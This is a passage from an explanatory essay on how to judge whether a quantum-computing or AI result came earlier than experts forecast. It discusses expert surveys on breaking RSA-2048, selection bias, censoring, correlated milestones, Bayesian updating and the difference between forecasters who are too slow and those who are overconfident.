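A result can also be compared with the trend in earlier estimates. Cain and colleagues say that the number of qubits fell by five orders of magnitude in two decades, or tenfold every four years. At that rate, getting from 20 million in 2019 to Gidney's 2025 figure should have taken a little over five years. It took six, so the result was roughly on schedule. Reaching the Sydney figure should have taken about nine years but took less than seven, so that result came about two and a half years early. Both comparisons ignore the newer designs' longer running times, so they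 overstate the progress. The trend also includes the Caltech result, so the earlier pace was probably slower, and both results would look earlier when compared with that pace.

### The yearly survey

Since 2019, Michele Mosca and Marco Piani of the security company evolutionQ have surveyed quantum-computing experts every year for the Global Risk Institute. They ask how likely it is that somebody will build a quantum computer able to factor a 2,048-bit number in less than 24 hours. Respondents answer for the next 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years.

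Respondents choose from seven ranges of probability, which Mosca and Piani (2024), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, list as:

- under 1%
- 1 to 5%
- 5 to 30%
- 30 to 70%
- 70 to 95%
- 95 to 99%
- over 99%

Mosca and Piani average the answers twice, first using the bottom of each person's range and then the top. Someone who thinks the chance is 35% and someone who thinks it is 65% both count as 30% in the first average and 70% in the second. The experts disagree a lot, but the gap between the two published averages comes from the width of the ranges in the question and doesn't measure that disagreement.

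| Survey | Respondents | Share giving more than 5% within ten years | Average chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 46% | Up to 31% |
| 2024 | 32 | 53% | 19–34% |
| 2025 | 26 | 73% | 28–49% |

The first row combines Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* with the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary*. The averages in the last row come from Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, which also gives 51–70% for fifteen years.

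These answers would be a good baseline for judging an actual break. Suppose someone factored a 2,048-bit number in under a day in 2029. The 2024 panel's average estimate of the chance of this within five years was at most 14%, so the surprise would be at least 2.8 bits. But 18 of the 32 respondents said less than 1%, so most of the panel would be surprised by more than 6.6 bits, which is more than the surprise of getting six heads in a row. As in other groups, a few people who gave much higher chances raise the average.

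The survey doesn't directly show whether a new estimate came early, because Mosca and Piani's main question is about the machine. An expert who expected estimates to fall quickly and hardware to improve slowly could have given the same answer as one who expected the reverse.

The survey's 24-hour limit weakens the connection further. A machine built to Gidney's 2025 design would not meet it, because breaking RSA-2048 would take five days. His calculation needs about ten separate runs of 12 hours each, so ten such machines working side by side could finish in time, but together they would need about nine million qubits, still about half the 2019 figure. The Sydney design could finish within a day with 381,000 qubits. Its estimate is therefore more relevant to the survey's question than Gidney's, provided that engineers can build the distant links.

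### What the rise in 2025 shows

Some of the experts who answered in 2025 named Willow, Gidney's estimate and progress with atoms as important advances. Their ten-year figures were also the highest since the survey began. The rise may mean that these results came sooner than experts had expected, but it has other possible causes.

The calendar explains part of it. In 2024, "within ten years" meant by 2034, and a year later it meant by 2035. The 2024 panel's lower average was 19% for ten years and 39% for fifteen, a rise of about four points for each extra year. If nobody had changed their mind, the next survey should have shown about 23%. The lower average was 28%, so only five of the nine points suggest a change of view. (Ivezic gives the earlier figure as 14%, which is the upper average for five years. With that mistake, the rise looks like fourteen points.)

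The panel also shrank by six. If the six who left had all said "under 1%" and nobody else had changed their mind, removing them would raise the average from the expected 23% to 28%, which accounts for the whole reported rise. This is an extreme case, and some views probably did change. The number of people giving the break roughly even odds or better within ten years rose from 10 to 13, even though the panel got smaller. But some of the 13 could be newcomers, and others may have moved up a range only because they had an extra year.

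Mosca and Piani avoided this problem in 2024 by following the 14 experts who had answered every survey since 2019. Their forecasts for any given calendar year had stayed fairly consistent, which suggests that progress up to 2024 had roughly matched what they expected. The whole panel's forecasts varied more. According to Ivezic, experts surveyed from 2019 to 2021 gave a break by the mid-2030s a higher chance than those surveyed in 2025. The panel had become more doubtful in between, so the latest rise is partly a return to its earlier view.

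Even when an expert really changes her mind, the size of the change doesn't show how much the result surprised her. Suppose she gives a 23% chance that the encryption will be broken by 2035, and raises it to 28% when she reads a new estimate. Her original 23% had to be an average of the chances she would give with and without the estimate, weighted by how likely she thought it was to appear. If she would have dropped to 18% without it, she must have given it a 50% chance of appearing, which is 1 bit of surprise. If she would have dropped only to 22.5%, she must have given it about a 9% chance, or about 3.5 bits.

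Her change of five points is the same in both cases. It depends on both how much the estimate matters for breaking encryption and how unexpected it was, and nobody asked her what she would have thought without it. For the same reason, an expert whose view doesn't change may have foreseen the estimate or may think that hardware is the main obstacle. Aaronson had "no idea" how much the Sydney result shortened the timeline and tentatively suggested a few months.

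### How far to trust the panel

Mosca and Piani have a commercial interest in the answers, which they declare in their reports, since evolutionQ sells products and services that protect against quantum attacks. The respondents supply the probabilities, and the main question has stayed the same since 2019, but Mosca and Piani choose whom to invite and how to present the results. Their reports stress that organisations may already face an "intolerable" risk. Many respondents also have a stake in the field, and more of the academics on the panel had company roles in the later surveys than in the earlier ones.

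Ivezic, who sells advice in the same market and promotes his own method of tracking progress, thinks that 26 people are too few. He warns that two or three of them changing their answers could produce a headline. This slightly overstates the problem, because moving one person from "5 to 30%" to "30 to 70%" raises the upper average by 1.5 points, so the 15-point rise from 34% to 49% would take ten such moves. His objection to the panel's make-up is stronger, since nobody on it is based in China, the country respondents see as most likely to catch up with North America.

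He also complains that the report was out of date when it reached readers, because the Sydney, Google and Caltech papers all appeared after the 2025 survey had closed. That is a fair objection for a bank deciding how soon to replace its encryption, but the timing helps in judging surprise, because experts answered without hindsight about those papers. The next survey can show how experts responded to them.

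### Roadmaps, extrapolations and deadlines

Company roadmaps come closer to a usable baseline for judging hardware demonstrations. Mosca and Piani cite published roadmaps from Google, IBM, Quantinuum and QuEra for the machines they intend to build. But a roadmap is a target that a company sets partly to attract customers and investors, and it seldom comes with a probability. Roadmaps are also little help in judging estimates of how many qubits are needed to break encryption, since a theorist can halve that number without any new hardware.

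In 2020, as Mosca and Piani describe it, Sevilla and Riedel instead extrapolated past progress in superconducting machines, roughly measured by effective logical qubits, to estimate when one could break RSA-2048. Their dates were later than those of the 2019 survey but broadly comparable. Sevilla and Riedel warned that the machine could come sooner if progress sped up, and Mosca and Piani add that the field was too young to give a long trend. Better codes also complicate the comparison. The Sydney block stores a logical qubit in about 64 physical qubits, so an existing machine that could run such a code would gain logical qubits without better hardware.

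It can make sense to set a deadline for replacing encryption well before the year in which a break becomes likely, so these deadlines aren't forecasts of when a break will happen. An attacker can copy encrypted data now and read it once a quantum computer can break the encryption. If that computer arrives in fourteen years, an organisation that needs five years to switch and wants its data to stay secret for ten more is already too late. Google aims to stop relying on RSA and ECC by 2029, and the US government plans to finish its switch by 2035. Gidney supports retiring vulnerable systems after 2030, but says this isn't because he expects a large enough quantum computer by then.

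In his 2023 slides, Bernstein gave a 50% chance that a secret quantum computer would break RSA-2048 by 2029 and a 50% chance that a public one would by 2032. He expected this much sooner than that year's panel, whose upper average was 31% for roughly 2033. Both forecasts are still open, and the first may be impossible to check, since whoever builds a secret machine has good reason not to reveal it.

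### How little anyone has factored

Sceptics object that quantum computers have so far factored only tiny numbers, such as 15. If the largest number factored had been growing steadily towards 2,048 binary digits, anyone could extend the trend and judge whether a new result was ahead of it. There is no such trend, and falling estimates of the resources needed to break encryption can't substitute for one.

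But the size of the largest factored number may also be a poor guide to how close a break is. By Gidney's figures, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes 742 logical qubits, while factoring a 2,048-bit number takes 1,399 and about six times as many of the most demanding operations. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in getting hundreds of logical qubits to work together at all. A team that managed this could go from factoring trivial numbers to breaking real keys fairly quickly, so the record might stay tiny until shortly before a break.

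The sceptics have a stronger case about hardware. Cain and colleagues say that today's most advanced processors have at most a few hundred physical qubits. Their group has trapped 6,100 atoms at once but has not computed with them. One respondent to the 2024 survey called the gap "enormous" and put the odds of breaking RSA at exactly zero within five years and near zero within ten. The same respondent also thought progress might at some point accelerate very suddenly.

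In Quanta Magazine, Mark Saffman, a Wisconsin physicist who is also chief scientist at another atom-based company, suggested an intermediate test. He would like to see 100 or 1,000 qubits get through a million rounds of error correction. At the speed the Caltech group assumes, a million rounds would take about 17 minutes, and the group's ten-day attack on ECC would take 864 million. Forecasters could estimate today how likely someone is to pass Saffman's test by a given date. When someone passed it, we could check those forecasts to see whether the result came early, instead of guessing from a survey about RSA.

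## From one early result to a claim about the pace of a field

Suppose somebody passes Saffman's test in 2028, and forecasters had given that a 5% chance. That would be a real surprise of 4.3 bits, and many people would conclude that quantum computing is advancing faster than its experts predicted. But that conclusion is about every milestone in the field, and people may be talking about this one only because it came early.

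### The early ones make the news

If perfectly calibrated forecasters predict 30 independent milestones, on average three will arrive before the date by which the forecasters gave them a 10% chance. The chance that at least one will be that early is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, so journalists will almost always have an early result to report even when a field's experts are perfectly calibrated.

Half the time, the most surprising of the 30 milestones will have an arrival percentile of 2.3% or lower. Superforecasters in 2022 gave AI that same 2.3% chance of winning an olympiad gold medal by 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If someone picked the medal out of 30 such milestones because it was the most surprising, the relevant figure is the chance that any of the 30 would look at least this surprising. That chance is 1 − 0.977³⁰, or 50%, so the surprise falls from 5.4 bits to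 1 bit. Christiano and Yudkowsky don't need this correction, because they chose the olympiad for their bet years before anyone knew the result.

People can also select forecasts instead of results, which tends to make forecasters look as if they expected progress too soon. In *2025 in AI predictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jessicata graded public predictions about 2025 and found that most had overestimated AI's advances. She points out that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. One of them had given a 60% chance that a model from OpenAI's o-series would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025.

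AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what it calls the loudest predictions. By 4 September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 predictions, and four of those had failed. The one success was the olympiad medal, which the site credits to Yudkowsky, although he had committed only to a chance above 16%. Someone who starts from famous predictions will mostly find forecasters who expected progress too soon, the opposite of what they would find by starting from famous results.

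### Milestones that have not arrived

If experts' median forecast for an event is 2040, the event can't be late until 2040 has passed. Before then, the only such events with known dates are the ones that came early. Statisticians call this gap in the data "censoring".

Suppose that at the end of 2024 experts gave each of 30 independent milestones a 10% chance of being reached by the end of 2026, and a median year of 2040. Any milestone reached by the end of 2026 will necessarily be about 14 years early. To judge the experts' forecasts, we also have to count the milestones that nobody has reached. The forecasts implied that about three of the 30 would be reached by then.

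| Reached by end of 2026 | Counting only those reached | Chance if the forecasts were right | Counting all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All about 14 years early | 18% for one or none | Perhaps slower than forecast |
| 3 | All about 14 years early | 59% for three or more | As forecast |
| 7 | All about 14 years early | 3% for seven or more | Faster than forecast |

The second column is the same in every row, so it says nothing about the pace of the field.

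When milestones have different probabilities, adding the probabilities gives the expected number achieved. In the 2016 survey, the experts' probabilities implied that about nine tasks would be achieved, close to the ten that Levermore counted. At least six of those ten came before their median years, but this does not by itself show that the experts' forecasts were too slow.

Cotra partly did this in Planned Obsolescence. When two of her forecasts for 2026 seemed too cautious, she reviewed all ten of her qualitative ones instead of writing only about the failures. But she did this five months before the end of the year, so her review has the same limit as Todd's.

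### Several surprises with one cause

AI milestones are seldom independent. Suppose our 30 milestones fall into five groups of six, and each group depends on one kind of system, so its milestones either all arrive early or none do. On average, three milestones will still arrive before their 10% dates. But the chance of six or more early results is 41%, compared with 7% if the milestones were independent. Six early results would be a reason to doubt the forecasters if the milestones were independent, but not if they were grouped this way.

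AI results in mathematics probably form a group of this sort. The olympiad medal, the high score on FrontierMath and the dozens of obscure theorems that AI proved in 2026 all seem to come from the same broad kind of system. Someone who misjudged in 2022 how good these systems would become at mathematics could have been wrong about all three for that one reason.

Dependence between results reduces the evidence they provide. If every pair of n results has the same correlation r, their average is as informative as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent results. For example, five results with a correlation of 0.8 are about as informative as 1.2 independent ones.

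The 2022 tournament shows how much this can matter. If its four AI outcomes were independent, we could add up the superforecasters' surprises and get 15 bits, as much as fifteen heads in a row. If one cause lay behind all four, the combined surprise could be as low as 5.4 bits, the surprise of the olympiad medal alone. (This treats each test figure as the chance of a score at least that high.)

Scores on tests that look unrelated may also be correlated. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, correlate quite closely with scores on tests of coding and AI research. It suggests they may all reflect a single underlying capability.

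The measurements can depend on one another too. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence forecasters use, found that repeated observations of AI progress depended heavily on a few sources. It also found that new versions of a benchmark didn't always keep the old scale. If one widely used measure exaggerates progress, every forecast checked against it will look too slow.

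### What one surprise does to an opinion

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that superforecasters expect AI progress later than the evidence warrants on most questions. Then she hears about the olympiad medal, which they had given a 2.3% probability. She thinks that probability was right if they don't have this bias, but should have been 20% if they do.

Before the result, she should have given a 4% chance (20% of 20%) that the forecasters were slow and AI would win the medal, and a 1.8% chance (2.3% of 80%) that they were not slow and AI would win anyway. AI did win, so only these two possibilities remain, and the first makes up about 68% of their total. Her probability that the forecasters were slow should therefore rise from 20% to about 68%.

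The answer depends heavily on what she assumes:

| Chance of the result if forecasters are slow | Chance if they aren't | Starting from 5% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3% | 31% | 68% | 90% |
| 40% | 2.3% | 48% | 81% | 95% |
| 20% | 8.6% | 11% | 37% | 70% |
| Nearly 100% | 50% | 9% | 33% | 67% |

The third row uses the domain experts' forecast for the medal instead of the superforecasters'. The last row is for someone who heard about the medal only because it was the most surprising of 30 independent milestones. At least one surprise that large had a 50% chance of appearing on the list if the forecasts were sound and was almost certain to appear if they were too slow, so the likelihood ratio is only 2. A reader who started with a 20% probability that the forecasts were too slow should end at 33%, about half the probability she would have reached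 by ignoring the selection.

All the rows leave out a third possibility, that the forecasters were overconfident. If a forecaster's curve is bell-shaped, an event she gives a 2.3% chance lies two standard deviations before her median. If her curve has the right centre but is half as wide as it should be, the event is really one standard deviation early, and its true chance is 16%. Suppose the reader divides the remaining 80% equally between forecasters who are overconfident to this degree and forecasters who are sound. After the medal, the reader should give 35% to slow, 57% to overconfident and 8% to sound. The result still counts against the forecasters, but slowness is no longer the most likely explanation.

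### Slow or too sure of themselves

A single early result can't distinguish very well between a forecaster who expects progress to be too slow and one who is overconfident. If a forecaster's curve has the right width but sits one standard deviation too late, early results that she gives a 2.3% chance will also happen 16% of the time. The two kinds of forecaster differ in how often results come later than they expect, as we can see by asking three forecasters for intervals that they think have a 90% chance of containing the date.

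| Forecaster | Before the interval | Inside it | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Right centre, half the right width | 20.5% | 59% | 20.5% |
| Right width, one standard deviation late | 26% | 74% | Under 1% |

The overconfident forecaster and the one who underestimates the pace of progress are both surprised by early results several times as often as they should be. But the overconfident one is surprised just as often by late results, while the other almost never is.

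Nicholas Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, found a way to test for overconfidence before any of the outcomes were known. In November 2024, Carlini, a machine-learning security researcher, had asked readers of his website for 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, given as 90% intervals instead of single numbers. One question was what share of human participants the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat in a programming contest.

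The readers' intervals for that question were so narrow and scattered that no answer could fall inside more than half of them. Readers who were unsure could have answered "0 to 100%", but few gave intervals anywhere near that wide. With bell-shaped curves, an interval that contains the answer only half the time must be about 2.4 times as wide to contain it nine times in ten.

One question like this doesn't prove overconfidence, since calibrated people who share the same information can all be wrong at once. But Carlini found the same pattern on every question. Nobody knew the answers when the questions were asked, so neither hindsight nor picking famous results can explain the pattern. He saw the overconfidence both in people who expected AI to take everyone's job and in people who expected it to come to nothing.

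His review can't show whether forecasters are slow, because he hadn't graded any answers and his readers may not resemble the experts newspapers quote. But it does make overconfidence a serious alternative explanation for any single surprise.

A larger set of forecasts can be checked against outcomes. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked where each outcome fell in the site's combined forecast. Across all the questions, he found no sign that the forecasts underestimated or overestimated the pace of progress.

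Although the forecasts were balanced overall, forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. When they overestimated, they were often far too confident. Outcomes fell below their 10th percentile more often than between their 10th and 50th percentiles. With calibrated forecasts, outcomes should fall below the 10th percentile only a quarter as often as between the 10th and 50th.

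Prieto doubts that every one of these measures tracks AI progress. One covered supercomputers that mostly run calculations unrelated to AI, and short-run counts of papers may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

### Are AI forecasters lastingly slow?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that researchers show a "persistent pattern" of expecting breakthroughs later than they come. It cites the 2021 forecasting contest on MATH and MMLU, and a follow-up for 2023 in which forecasters again predicted scores that were too low, and experts predicted even lower ones. It also cites OpenAI's o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 25% within months of the test's release.

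This evidence is weaker than it looks. MATH and MMLU scores rose together as language models improved, and Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 were close to the actual scores on both. A sudden jump on FrontierMath shows fast progress, but it shows that forecasters underestimated that progress only if they had predicted a lower score.

Recent forecasts are stronger evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026 and asked what METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. By 8 May, while the survey was still open, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, already in the range of the median forecasts from experts and superforecasters with more than seven months to go. These forecasters seem to have been too cautious even though they had several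 years of underestimates to learn from.

On the other side are forecasters who expected too much of the same kind of test. The scenario AI 2027 had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, reaching 85% by mid-2025. The actual figure was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, and the outcome was 81%. (Faulty questions may have held scores down, though Epoch AI doubted that they explained the gap.)

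The 421 people in that survey were unusually bullish about AI, since half of them expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030. Yet they underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, expecting $16 billion when it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, which was an overestimate, as only about 0.6% did.

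Revisions don't settle the matter either. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had argued for later dates than AI 2027's, reports that three of the scenario's authors moved towards its view during 2025. Early in 2026 two of them, Kokotajlo and Lifland, moved back towards earlier dates. By August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's dates had become slightly earlier again. Forecasters who consistently expected progress to be too slow would usually revise towards earlier dates, which fits 2026 but not 2025. But these authors already expected much faster progress than most people did, so they are a poor sample of forecasters in general.

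Forecasters have underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise so often that bad luck is an unlikely explanation, even if we count related tests as one. The evidence for a general bias about AI is much weaker, because the same people have often overestimated progress on other things, as the 2022 tournament's forecasters did with hydrogen and carbon capture. Even on benchmarks, it isn't clear that the bias will last, because Todd and Steinhardt both say or show that their forecasts improved after earlier misses.

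### A record that would decide it

To settle the dispute, somebody would have to fix a list of questions in advance and score every one. Each question should be about the value of a score, price or quantity on a given date, rather than the year it will reach some level. Every question then has an answer when its date comes, so slow results stay in the count. Forecasters should also give several percentiles so reviewers can compare early surprises with late ones.

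The list must cover subjects that don't all depend on the same systems. Suppose slow forecasters are one standard deviation too cautious, as in the table above. Progress would then beat their median 84% of the time, compared with 50% for forecasters who are calibrated or merely overconfident. With twelve independent subjects, progress would beat the median on ten or more about 70% of the time if forecasters are slow, and about 2% of the time if they aren't. Ten or more would therefore be strong evidence that forecasters are slow, but not if all twelve were tests of the same language models, because the results wouldn't be independent.

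The same people would also have to answer over several rounds, with time to see their scores and learn from their errors. If they still kept underestimating progress, the bias could be called lasting. LEAP's monthly surveys come closest to this design, though many of its questions won't be resolved until 2030 or later.

Even a good forecasting record might not carry over to forecasts of human-level AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that nobody can yet score those forecasts, and that people may be calibrated about next year's test results but not about vaguer, more distant events. Short records can also favour the wrong forecaster. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. Until the catastrophe happens, a forecaster who correctly says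 2% every year will score slightly worse than one who says 0%, and there is an even chance that it won't happen for 34 years.
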